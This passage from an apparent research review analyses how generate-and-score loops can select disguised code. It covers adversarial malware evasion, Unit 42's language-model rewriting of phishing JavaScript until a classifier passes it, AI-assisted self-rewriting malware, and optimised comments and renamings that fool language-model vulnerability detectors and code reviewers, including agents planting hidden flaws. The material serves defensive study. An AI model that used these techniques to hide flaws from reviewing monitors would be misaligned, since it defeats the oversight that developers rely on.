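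Equivalent substitution replaces one instruction or construction with another that does the same job, such as one kind of loop with another in source code. Such changes of style can fool a classifier that identifies who wrote a program, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue that they would not be enough against a malware classifier that captures what the program does. Substitution works to the extent that the classifier has learned one way of writing a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

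These changes can raise a risk score as well as lower it, and the loop keeps the versions that pass. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, adapted several of the tools to make harmless programs look malicious, and found the adapted tools about as successful as the originals. In Košťál and Jureček's experiments, 3,001 malicious files that EMBER had missed became detectable after modification, nearly all because of a tool targeting a different classifier.

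### How researchers check that malware still works

Many studies argue that their changes preserve behaviour by design and do little further testing. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on Android classifiers and finds that most checked whether a modified app could be repackaged and installed, typically on a small number of samples. An app that installs can still crash when it opens, or run normally without its harmful function. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their apps on an emulator, but describe this as a smoke test that could not explore every path. *DMLDroid* (2025) went further by comparing logs of what the original and altered apps did, and found that over 95% of the altered apps kept their malicious behaviour.

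Comparing behaviour is difficult because malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, depending on network conditions and timing, and some malware deliberately stays dormant. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) therefore ran each original program and each altered version five times in a sandbox. They identified the system calls (requests to Windows functions) that the original made consistently across its runs. The altered version passed if all of those calls appeared somewhere in its own five runs. By this test, 89% kept their behaviour.

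The researchers treat 89% as a lower bound because ordinary variation could explain some of the failures. But the true figure could also be lower, because the test would pass a program that lost a function in four of its five runs, or one that lost something the original did only occasionally.

Tarallo attacks a classifier that scores the sequence of system calls a program makes when it runs, so the study could compare editing recorded sequences with altering the malware itself. When the researchers edited only the recordings, adding at most 20% to their length, they fooled the classifier 97% of the time on one collection of malware. They then altered malware from the same collection and ran it under the same limit, and 57% to 75% of the runs fooled the classifier, depending on the strategy. The paper's headline success rate of up to 99% for real programs comes from its narrowest setting,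 in which 72 of 73 runs succeeded.

These results make it hard to interpret studies that never run their samples. Košťál and Jureček released 77,943 modified Windows programs in two sets, one labelled by malware family and the other by type. EMBER accepted at least one modified version of 98.35% of the originals it had detected in the family set, and of 92.20% in the type set. They left functional testing out of scope and acknowledge that such files are sometimes faulty, so these percentages are upper limits on the true evasion rate.

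That rate might be only slightly lower if these tools preserve behaviour about as well as Tarallo does. It might also be much lower, because Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier Android attack broke most of the apps it changed. Košťál and Jureček's quality checks also give some reason for caution, because one tool repeatedly returned the same file for different programs, and a single file can't preserve the behaviour of them all. The researchers removed those files, but their checks didn't involve running any files and would have missed less obvious failures.

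Their rates are also better than a single tool would have achieved, because the researchers ran up to six tool configurations on each file and generally kept the version with the lowest EMBER score.

### Three Windows classifiers and a sandbox

*PhantomCall* reports both acceptance and preserved behaviour, which makes its results easier to use. The attack adds small functions that run but have no effect, and uses a score-guided search to choose where to put them. The study tested it on three classifiers. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes. MalGraph examines the blocks of code inside functions and the graph of which functions call which others. SAFE+GNN uses only the call graph and a numerical summary of each function.

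The researchers set two thresholds for each classifier, one that falsely flags 0.1% of harmless programs and one that falsely flags 1%. To check behaviour, they ran the original twice and the altered version once, then compared the order of the system calls. The last column below is the product of the two rates before it, and estimates how often the attack produced malware that the classifier accepted and that was still harmful.

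| Classifier | False alarms allowed | Accepted | Behaviour preserved | Accepted and still harmful (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| MalConv | 1% | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 85% | 97% | 82% |

The estimate is rough, partly because the sandbox test covered only programs that made at least 20 system calls in both original runs. The test also used a single cut-off for each group of samples, set near the upper end of ordinary variation, so a program that normally behaves very consistently could change a fair amount and still pass. Even so, a far larger share of the accepted files were working malware than in an unguided PDF search, where the share was about one in a thousand.

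Of the 1,706 altered programs tested, 147 failed. For MalConv and MalGraph, the main cause seems to have been malware that reads extra data from a fixed position in its own file. The attack left the data intact but moved it, so the program read from the wrong place. The attack was designed to preserve each program's behavior, but the design relied on an assumption that wasn't true of every program.

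The attack's success also depended on changing something the classifier measures. MalGuise, an earlier attack that alters the flow of code but adds no functions, got 91% of samples past MalGraph at the looser threshold and only 1.9% past SAFE+GNN. *PhantomCall* reports that removing the added functions from its own attack cut success against SAFE+GNN from 97.4% to 0.9%.

### Trying a disguise on another classifier

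*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that malware altered to fool one detector usually does not fool others, whereas an altered image that fools one image classifier often does. The paper adds that real systems rarely rely on a single detector.

Košťál and Jureček's results mostly agree. Tools that searched against EMBER were very good at evading EMBER but not very good at evading commercial antivirus products, and most of the ten leading products resisted them. EMBER was a weak target, detecting only 42% of the unmodified programs in the family set, compared with 97.6% for its successor, EMBER2024. The tools had little success against EMBER2024 even when they searched against it directly.

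Random changes sometimes carried over to other detectors better than learned ones. Košťál and Jureček cite tests of AMG, a tool that learned to evade EMBER for 54% of samples. Its success fell to 11% against MalConv and to an average of 2.3% against commercial products. When AMG chose changes at random, it evaded those products 11.65% of the time. In one test of Gym-malware, the typical number of antivirus engines, out of 65, that flagged a file fell from 54 to 26 after learned changes and to 16 after random ones. This is probably because the learned searches concentrated on peculiarities of one classifier that other products didn't share.

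*PhantomCall* also scanned 5,029 of its accepted files with four antivirus engines. Bitdefender, Norton and Microsoft Defender each missed between 14% and 18% of them, and ClamAV missed 74%. The rates for MalGuise's files were within three percentage points of these on every engine, so the results may depend more on the engines than on either disguise.

Disguises transfer better between classifiers that examine the same thing, as the PDF experiments suggested. Digregorio and colleagues tested their altered malware on a second classifier that, like the first, reads system calls, and between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. The comparison is imperfect because the second classifier missed much of the original malware at its recommended threshold, so the researchers had to use thresholds that raised false alarms on 10% to 33% of harmless programs.

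Commercial products may be easy to evade directly even when attacks on other detectors transfer poorly to them. MalwareTotal, another tool in Košťál and Jureček's review, reportedly got 93% and 99% of samples past two such products. Once a held-out scorer's verdicts start to guide the search, that scorer becomes another target.

Malware that a classifier wrongly passes can also damage later classifiers. Košťál and Jureček trained new classifiers on data that included modified malware labelled as harmless, as could happen if someone relied on an earlier classifier's verdicts. In the family set, when these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of modified malware that passed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary test files, which combines missed malware and false alarms, stayed at 0.996. A coding loop that saved its accepted output as examples of safe code would run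 a similar risk. When the modified malware was labelled correctly, training on it generally improved detection, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

### A fixed payload and a program that can change

As with the PDF files, these evasion rates don't indicate how often a coding loop ends in disguised code. The malware tools have to keep a fixed payload, whereas a language model whose draft is rejected can write a program that provides the same feature with almost entirely different code and without the flaw. The coding loop is more like the malware tools when the model revises the draft so lightly that the flaw survives.

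A language model also avoids some of the difficulties that malware tools face. It writes source code instead of patching a finished file, so it doesn't risk moving data that the program has to find at a fixed location. Its code tends to look plausible because it learned from code that people wrote. Preprocessing can delete borrowed code that never runs, but it would often leave code that was replaced with an equivalent, which is probably the change a model makes most readily.

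A second scanner might help less against accidental disguises than the malware studies suggest. Malware disguises often failed against other classifiers, at least partly because a search had tuned them to one classifier. Blind regeneration does no such tuning. If a flaw passes only because the generator happened to write something the first scanner has no rule for, the second may well lack that rule too. AMG's random changes evaded commercial products about five times as often as its learned ones, which also suggests that untuned disguises transfer better.

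## Malicious JavaScript rewritten by a language model until the verdict changes

The tools in the PDF, Windows and Android studies mostly changed malware mechanically, by inserting or rearranging pieces of a file. In December 2024, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an experiment in which a language model rewrote the malware, which is much closer to what a coding assistant does. The malware in the report, *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, was JavaScript, the language that web pages run in a visitor's browser, and included scripts from phishing pages that steal passwords.

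### The loop and its results

The language model rewrote the script using a fixed set of instructions, each for changing the script's form. A second program simulated many possible paths through each rewritten script and listed what the script could do, such as redirecting the visitor or contacting a server. If the list differed from the original's, the system discarded the rewrite. A deep-learning classifier that reads scripts without running them scored the rest. The system then continued rewriting from the version with the lowest score.

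Unit 42 repeated this on a few hundred malicious scripts, and the classifier's verdict changed from malicious to harmless for 88% of them. That is an evasion rate as defined here, provided the behaviour check was right. A matching list is good evidence that a script still works, but the list comes from a simulation, and Unit 42 doesn't report testing the rewritten phishing pages in a real browser.

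In the one example that the report follows from start to finish, the score began at almost 100%. The first rewrite lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points, the second brought it to about 91%, and the third brought it below 1%. A classifier that returned only "malicious" or "harmless" would probably have given the same answer for the original and the first two rewrites, so here the search benefited from seeing the score. In the PDF experiments, a search also worked without seeing a score.

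Unit 42 also uploaded this example to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many vendors' scanners. Thirteen vendors had flagged the original script, but none flagged the final version, even four days later. The rewriting loop had not used these vendors' verdicts, so they served as a held-out test.

This looks like much better transfer than in the Windows studies, where disguises tuned to one classifier often failed against others. But the result comes from a single script, chosen by the people who ran the test. Unit 42 writes that the rewriting significantly reduced vendor detections more generally, though it gives no figures for the other samples.

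Another possible explanation for the drop from 13 detections to zero is that some vendors recognised the original script because they already had it, or something very close to it, on file. Any substantial rewrite would then have got past those vendors, whether or not a classifier had guided it, and the drop would reflect how they recognise known scripts more than it reflects the search. Unit 42 could have tested this by uploading a few unguided rewrites, but it reports no such comparison.

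### Whether the rewrites look natural

Attackers were disguising JavaScript long before language models existed, often with tools such as obfuscator.io. These tools change code in predictable ways, so defenders can learn to recognise their output. Unit 42 argues that a language model's rewrites are harder to spot because they look more like code a person wrote.

To test this, the researchers applied both methods to a random set of scripts and measured the text entropy of the results, meaning how random the text is. The usual formula is

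H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. Entropy is low when a few characters dominate and high when many characters appear about equally often. The entropy of the model's rewrites was much closer to that of the original scripts than the tool's was.

Entropy is a crude measure of how natural code looks. With the formula above, shuffling all the characters in a script would turn it into gibberish but leave its entropy unchanged. (Unit 42 doesn't say which formula it used.) The result still suggests that the model avoided the random-looking text that obfuscation tools produce, which matters because some scanners treat high entropy as a warning sign. Unit 42 doesn't report how often scanners caught each kind of rewrite, so it is unclear how much better, if at all, the model's rewrites evade detection.

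### Using the rewrites to improve the classifier

The second half of the experiment used the same technique for defence. Unit 42 took real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, produced 10,000 rewritten versions, and added them to the classifier's training data. The retrained classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

Splitting the data by date was a good choice, because a deployed classifier also has to recognise new malware after learning from old malware. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because Unit 42 doesn't give the original detection rate or say whether the 10% is relative. If the classifier had been catching 60% of the scripts, it would now catch either 66% or 70%. Unit 42 also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a classifier that had started flagging more scripts of every kind would catch more malware too.

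Unit 42 suggests that retraining made the classifier less sensitive to superficial changes, and its examples of later detections fit this. In November 2024, the retrained classifier caught several phishing scripts that were not yet on VirusTotal and closely resembled existing scripts. One was similar to a script from May 2022, but could also send stolen passwords out through Telegram. Malware changes in small ways over time even when nobody is trying to evade a particular classifier, and the model's rewrites seem to have imitated those changes reasonably well.

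Retraining enabled the classifier to detect some of the disguised code it had previously passed. This worked because the labels were correct. Every rewrite started from known malware, and the behaviour check gave some assurance that it was still harmful. When Košťál and Jureček labelled modified malware as harmless, training on it had the opposite effect.

The report gives no results for the rewriting search against the retrained classifier, if anyone tried it. The 10% therefore measures better detection of ordinary new malware, and we don't know how far the 88% would fall. A security vendor was also testing its own classifier, in an article that promotes the product now using the retrained version.

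### What a coding loop has in common with this one

Two features made Unit 42's loop select disguised code. The behaviour check removed rewrites that were no longer harmful, as the sandbox did for the PDFs, and choosing the lowest score selected the remaining rewrite that looked least suspicious. If the loop had not chosen the lowest score, its variants would still have worked but would not have been especially likely to pass the classifier.

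The instructions also mattered, perhaps more than either of the other factors. They called only for changes of form, so the model was never directed to make a script safe.

| | Unit 42's loop | A typical coding loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | All malicious | Mostly safe, some with flaws |
| What the model is asked to do | Change the form and keep the behaviour | Fix the reported flaw and keep the feature |
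| What the behaviour check protects | The harm | The feature, if the project has tests |
| Which version continues | The one with the lowest score | Usually the latest one |

An ordinary coding loop has no check that a flaw is still present. This difference matters little if the language model rarely broke the scripts it rewrote, because the check would then have discarded few rewrites, and removing it would have changed the 88% only slightly. Unit 42 doesn't report how many rewrites the check discarded. Coding models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one would presumably break fewer scripts.

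The coding products in the first section mostly revise one version until the findings are gone. A system that writes several versions and keeps the one with the lowest risk score is more like Unit 42's loop, but its candidates can include real repairs.

The biggest difference is therefore the instruction. An instruction to fix a missing input check clearly calls for adding one. But if a model is told to keep revising the code until the scanner reports nothing, as in Snyk's suggested rules, it could also succeed by disguising the flaw. That instruction is still very different from Unit 42's, but it is more similar than an instruction to fix the missing check.

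### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

In the experiment, researchers ran the loop on their own computers. Malware can also request a new version of itself from a language model after it has infected a machine. Official threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe one unfinished malware family built to do this.

Google's threat analysts found the PROMPTFLUX malware family in early June 2025. It was designed to ask Google's Gemini model for new code that would evade antivirus software, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But in the samples Google examined, the author had switched off the function that would install the new code, and the malware couldn't yet compromise a device or network. Google classed it as experimental.

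Judging by Google's description, PROMPTFLUX also had no risk scorer in its loop. It requested new versions on a schedule, with no feedback on whether a scanner had caught the old version or would accept the new one, so it was closer to blind regeneration than to Unit 42's search. It also lacked a behaviour check like Unit 42's, and relied on the model to follow an instruction to keep the essential parts.

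The detailed table in Google's report separates AI-enabled malware used "in active operations" from malware that disguises its own code. The report's summary can give a different impression because it mentions one soon after the other. Google added more malware families in the February and May 2026 editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

| Malware | What the language model does | Status according to Google |
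|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts for ransomware while it runs | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs other malware | Probably proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect files and system information | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps search an infected computer for secrets | Observed in operations |
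| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless-looking filler code for the malware | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK as a demonstration, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

HONESTCUE may be the nearest thing in these reports to a real regenerate-until-pass loop, although the evidence is indirect. Google's February report describes many samples with small successive changes, all uploaded to VirusTotal by the same submitter, who was "potentially testing antivirus capabilities". If that is right, someone was changing the malware, checking the verdicts and trying again by hand. Google doesn't say whether a language model made those changes. (One sentence in the May report credits HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX's self-rewriting,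 but this seems to be a mix-up, since the table beside it describes the two correctly.)

The clearest case of model-written disguise in use is the filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, both of which Google's May report links to suspected Russian attackers. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like a routine administrative script. In CANFAIL, the model left comments explaining that some blocks of code were unused, which revealed the filler to anyone reading the source. Google infers that the attackers asked for this filler, but doesn't report how many scanners it evaded or whether scanner verdicts guided the writing.

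By November 2026, Google was focused on attacks that AI systems carry out with little human direction. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Matthews (2026) quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at greater scale. Disguise matters less to an attacker who can get in before the victim installs an update.

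In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 tried to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches real targets. It started with a broad set of 405 samples that included ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection, and all 12 had triggered alerts. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers think a language model partly wrote. Most of the other samples were demonstrations, security tests or malware that only used AI branding.

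Unit 42's 2026 study concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection", which is surprising given its own 88% figure from 2024, but the two results involve different defences. The 2024 classifier analysed only the code, while the products in the 2026 study also monitored programs as they ran. A rewrite that preserves behaviour leaves those products much the same behaviour to detect. Behavioural analysis flagged one fake recipe application, for instance, after a valid digital signature had initially helped it past static checks.

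The 2026 count is still weak evidence about self-rewriting malware. The endpoint records end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX, and the samples came from collections of already identified malware. Unit 42 also searched for each sample by its hash, a fingerprint of the exact file. Malware that rewrote itself would have a new hash each time, so this search would miss the new versions even if they had reached many computers.

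## Vulnerable source code and the language models that check it

The malware in the previous sections was designed to cause harm, but most unsafe code is an ordinary program with a mistake in it. Software teams increasingly use a language model to check new code for such mistakes before merging it, and some projects decide whether to merge based on the model's verdict alone.

Rewriting disguises vulnerable code more easily than it disguises malware, because a rewrite aimed at something else will usually leave the flaw in place. The new version may then look different enough to pass the classifier.

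### Edits that should not change the verdict

Renaming a local variable, rewording a comment or adding code that never runs leaves a flaw as exploitable as before, so a detector that relied only on the code's behaviour would classify it the same way after the change.

A language model reads source code as text, including the names and comments. In most of the code it learned from, these accurately suggest what a variable holds or explain where a check takes place. Using them is sensible, and human reviewers do it too, but it means that rewording them can change the verdict. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) describes a related bias, in which models recognise a familiar code pattern and overlook a small but meaningful bug inside it.

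The effect varies a lot between edits. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, replaced the names and text strings in their test functions with neutral placeholders. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on flawed code and on safe code, fell by only 1%. The models missed more flaws but raised fewer false alarms. Rewriting the logic in equivalent forms lowered accuracy more. Splitting a compound condition into separate steps reduced it by 1.3% on average, while negating a condition and swapping its two branches reduced it by 15.8%.

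One small model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across these rewrites. The researchers credit a training task that encouraged it to treat altered versions of the same code alike.

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) cuts each program down to the statements involved in a suspected flaw before a model judges it. This removes the comments, so deleting them beforehand changed nothing. Renaming the function parameters left the share of flaws caught at 80.5% on one collection of programs, but lowered it from 95% to 70% on another. Inserting code that never runs lowered it to 63% on that second collection.

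### Complete resistance

Nobody chose the edits behind these averages for their effect on the verdict. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) measured how many verdicts would survive if someone searched for an edit that would change them. They gave six models 5,000 C and C++ functions with known flaws. For each flaw a model caught, they tried five edits: renaming a variable, adding a comment, adding an unused definition, adding a block that the compiler skips, and adding a branch that never runs. Each edit contained text they had optimised to make a model call flawed code safe.

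Their main measure, complete resistance, is the share of caught flaws that the model still catches under every edit:

complete resistance = flaws caught before editing and after each of the five edits / flaws caught before editing

If a model catches 100 flaws but misses 87 of them under at least one edit, its complete resistance is 13%. The table shows results for text optimised on a separate model and then used unchanged on all six.

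| Model | Flaws caught before editing | Safe functions flagged | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 17% | 0.3% |
| CodeAstra | 69% | 70% | 5.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99% | not reported | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22% | 11% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 54% | 56.0% |

When Sun and colleagues optimised the text directly on CodeAstra, a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, the model caught only 4 of the 3,454 flaws it had caught before.

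The researchers checked the syntax of the edited functions and compiled a sample of 1,434. Every edit compiled except for 9.1% of the renamings, which they counted as failed attempts. They don't claim that the edited code behaves the same when run, because the functions came without the programs needed to run them. This gap in the evidence is smaller than it was for malware, since comments and skipped blocks can't affect a compiled program, though a faulty renaming that still compiled could.

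Complete resistance also doesn't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every function would score 100%. GPT-5-mini, which did best, flagged 54% of safe functions, so some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to flag code. If someone applied the most effective of the five edits to each flawed function, GPT-5-mini would still flag 41% of them, a smaller share than it flagged among unedited safe functions.

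CodeAstra flagged flawed and safe functions at almost the same rate, so a pass gave almost no information even on unedited code. By the odds rule in the first section, a pass from CodeAstra multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1.03, compared with 0.58 for a pass from GPT-5-mini.

### Random text and optimised text

For the comment edit, Sun and colleagues also tried random text of the same length. The random comments flipped 13.2% of the verdicts on flaws the model had caught, while the optimised comments flipped 91.5%.

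The second figure matches their result for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, so that was apparently the model in this comparison. It was especially easy to fool, as the same optimised comments flipped only 18% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts and 4% of StarCoder2's. The gap between random and optimised text was also much smaller for renaming. Random names flipped 7% to 30% of verdicts, depending on the model, and names optimised on a separate model flipped 1% to 35%. Optimisation helped renaming mainly when the researchers ran it on the target model, where the names flipped 16% to 93% of verdicts.

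Blind regeneration is more like the random edits than the optimised ones, because the scorer has no influence on what the generator writes next. The optimised text came from a long search with access to a model's internal workings, and no ordinary coding loop runs such a search.

But 13.2% is the rate for a single try, and a loop tries again. If every caught flaw had an independent 13.2% chance of escaping detection on each try, random comments would hide 51% of them within five tries and 91%, about the rate for optimised text, within seventeen. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are surely harder to hide than others. In the extreme case where the same 13.2% of flaws always escape detection and the rest never do, repeating would add nothing. Sun and colleagues don't report how often different random comments hid the same flaws.

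This calculation assumes that the flaw remains in every version, but many drafts from blind regeneration won't contain it. We can therefore learn from the random edits something about the flawed drafts in a loop, but not how many of the drafts are flawed.

Flipped verdicts may also be a smaller problem than flaws the model misses from the start. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B missed 78% of the flaws in their original form, and the 13.2% applies only to those it caught. Out of 100 flawed functions, it would pass about 78 unedited and another 3 after a random comment was added. With a scorer this weak, most flawed drafts pass on the first try, so a blind loop rarely depends on a chance change in wording.

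Code regenerated with a detector's feedback probably falls between random text and text optimised to evade detection, because the generator gets some information about the detector but nobody optimises the code against it. *ALIBI* (2026) studies adaptive attacks, in which an AI agent uses misleading comments to deceive a detector. A coding assistant normally isn't trying to deceive, but the detector's explanation might still lead it to hide a flaw.

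Windows malware tuned to one classifier often failed against others, but text tuned to one language model often worked against another. It hid 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o had caught before, counting a flaw as hidden if any of the five edits worked. A second language model may therefore be a weaker held-out scorer than a second antivirus product. GPT-5-mini was harder to fool, at 44%. Text tuned on a larger model did only slightly better against GPT-5-mini in the one edit tested.

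### Routine changes to real projects

A coding assistant moves repeated code into a shared function, adds a check, or reorganises a loop, so random text is a poor imitation of what it writes. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of this kind and is probably the closest match to blind variation.

Researchers gave AI agents C and C++ projects with known flaws and asked for an input that would crash the program. They had noticed that an agent could succeed on one version of a project and fail on the next, even though both contained the same flaw. In one networking library, a small reorganisation that put two function calls in separate files led the agent to follow a false lead.

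Zhu and colleagues then collected 21 common kinds of change from real projects and had a language model apply them without targeting the flaw. They ran each project's tests and confirmed that the original crashing input still crashed the program. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, fell from 63.3% to 36.8% on average. Artificial changes, such as reformatting the code or inserting code that never runs, lowered it only to 49.7%. Combining three of the changes from real projects lowered it to 20%.

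So the sort of changes programmers make can hide a flaw fairly often, even when nobody has optimised them to do so. Even with four times the usual budget, the agent's success rate on the changed code was about 20 percentage points lower than on the original.

These figures would overstate the number of wrong passes in a merge check, because the agents had a harder job than giving a verdict. The agent ran out of budget in only 20% of the failures that the researchers examined, and in the rest it submitted an input that didn't trigger any flaw. An agent that misidentifies the flaw might still reject the code, and in a loop with feedback the generator would then repair something that wasn't broken.

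Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, which probably also contributed to the drop. When a task is selected because an agent can solve it, almost any change is likely to make it harder for that agent. None of the 21 changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, but a few helped other models. One change raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 16.7% to 26.7%.

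### Verdicts that flip both ways

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that some edits improve detection. The researchers applied 19 obfuscation techniques to 565 flawed files in four programming languages and tested 15 models, which had to name the right type of flaw to get credit. Depending on the collection of files, obfuscation turned a success into a failure in 7.5% to 10.7% of tests and a failure into a success in 6.4% to 8.1%. The researchers suggest that some edits remove misleading surface cues, so the model focuses on the logic.

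The most damaging technique was virtualisation, which replaces ordinary code with instructions for a custom interpreter. It defeated detection in up to about 80% of cases in C and C++. A coding assistant is unlikely to write virtualised code by accident.

When Li, Li and colleagues counted any reported flaw as a detection, obfuscation rarely reduced detection and often increased it. That standard is closer to a merge check, where any report might block the code. However, they scored only files with a known flaw, so a model that began flagging all strange-looking code would also seem to improve. Natural-looking rewrites would not trigger the same reports.

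For an average accuracy figure, flips in opposite directions cancel out, but a loop keeps only the versions that pass. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, provides a good example. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and tested eight models on them with no comments and then with misleading comments that vouched for the code. The change in detection was not statistically significant for any model, and he concludes that such comments are a small threat. The individual verdicts were less stable than the averages:

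| Model | Flaws caught without comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 12 | 17 |

Llama 3.3 caught almost the same number of flaws both times, but the second time it missed 12 of the 72 it had caught at first, or 17%. For the three models at the bottom of the table, this share ranges from 14% to 23%, similar to the 13.2% that Sun and colleagues got with random text. Thornton ran each test only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A loop would still accept code whose flaw was missed because of random variation.

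Thornton used fixed comments and did not test an attacker who adapts them, which probably explains much of the contrast with Sun and colleagues' results for optimised text. He also found flaws that the models tended to miss regardless of the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that leaks a secret through the time a comparison takes. Other flaws depended on the order in which two events happen, or on several access rules that are each correct but unsafe together. Code with flaws like these is already disguised, and blind regeneration would let it through without any change of wording.

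### Whether newer and larger models do better

In Thornton's test, the stronger models also stopped detecting a far smaller share of the flaws they had caught than the open models did. Opus 4.6 stopped detecting one of 95, and GPT-5.2 three of 92. But the programs were short and contained one flaw each, so this may mainly show that they were easy for the best models. GPT-5-mini, the newest model in Sun and colleagues' study, was also by far the most resistant, although its many false alarms complicate the comparison.

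Model size alone doesn't explain much of the difference in robustness. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, had a complete resistance below 1%, compared with 12% for the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2. UniXcoder is far smaller than either and was barely affected by equivalent rewrites. Li, Li and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting in one passage that models above 8 billion parameters hold up better and in another that larger models are less stable.

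A model's robustness also depends on the agent software around it. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested how well agents repair faults in code after the surrounding project is rewritten in an equivalent form. One Qwen model was among the most robust in one agent set-up and the most fragile in another, so the ranking of the models differed between the two.

On unaltered code, the models of 2026 are much better scorers than most of those Sun and colleagues tested. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 82% of flaws and flagged 15% of safe code, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% and flagged 36%. Codex was more accurate overall, but code that Opus passes is somewhat more likely to be safe. By the odds rule, a pass from Opus multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.14, compared with 0.21 for Codex. The test had only 150 samples, and the paper argues for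 specialised security models, one of which ranked first in the test.

The newest models are better at detecting flaws, but they are still unreliable when someone hides the flaws on purpose. In *CyberDual* (2026), one AI agent planted flaws in real projects, and reviewing agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol checked the changes. The reviewers often missed flaws that imitated a project's own fixes or sat among genuine maintenance work. They failed in different ways, so a second reviewer might catch some of what the first one missed. Some of the failures had little to do with how the code looked, because the reviewers had not read the planted lines or had not run the changed code.

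## Programs resampled until they pass their tests

A regenerate-until-pass loop can let through bad code even when nobody edits a program to hide anything. One such loop samples programs from a language model until one passes its unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. The tests act as the scorer, and they are meant to keep out incorrect code rather than malicious code, although some bugs are also security flaws.

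In mid-2024, resampling code until it passed its tests looked like an inexpensive way to make weak models perform like strong ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's own tests. Because the same tests scored the attempts and defined success, an incorrect fix that passed them would have counted as a solution.

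### A second set of tests

In November 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much these wrong passes limit resampling. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with basic unit tests. Other researchers had already written much larger test suites for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and had shown that some programs pass the basic tests but fail the larger ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the basic tests as the scorer and the larger suites as a held-out scorer, and counted such programs as wrong passes.

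The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen, to GPT-4o, and included the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. The researchers used at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and at least 50 for each MBPP task. For Command Light, a weak model, they collected 1,000 programs per HumanEval task, and on many tasks none passed.

Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among the programs that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. As the first section explained, this share limits the accuracy resampling can reach. For several models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of tries would let them catch up.

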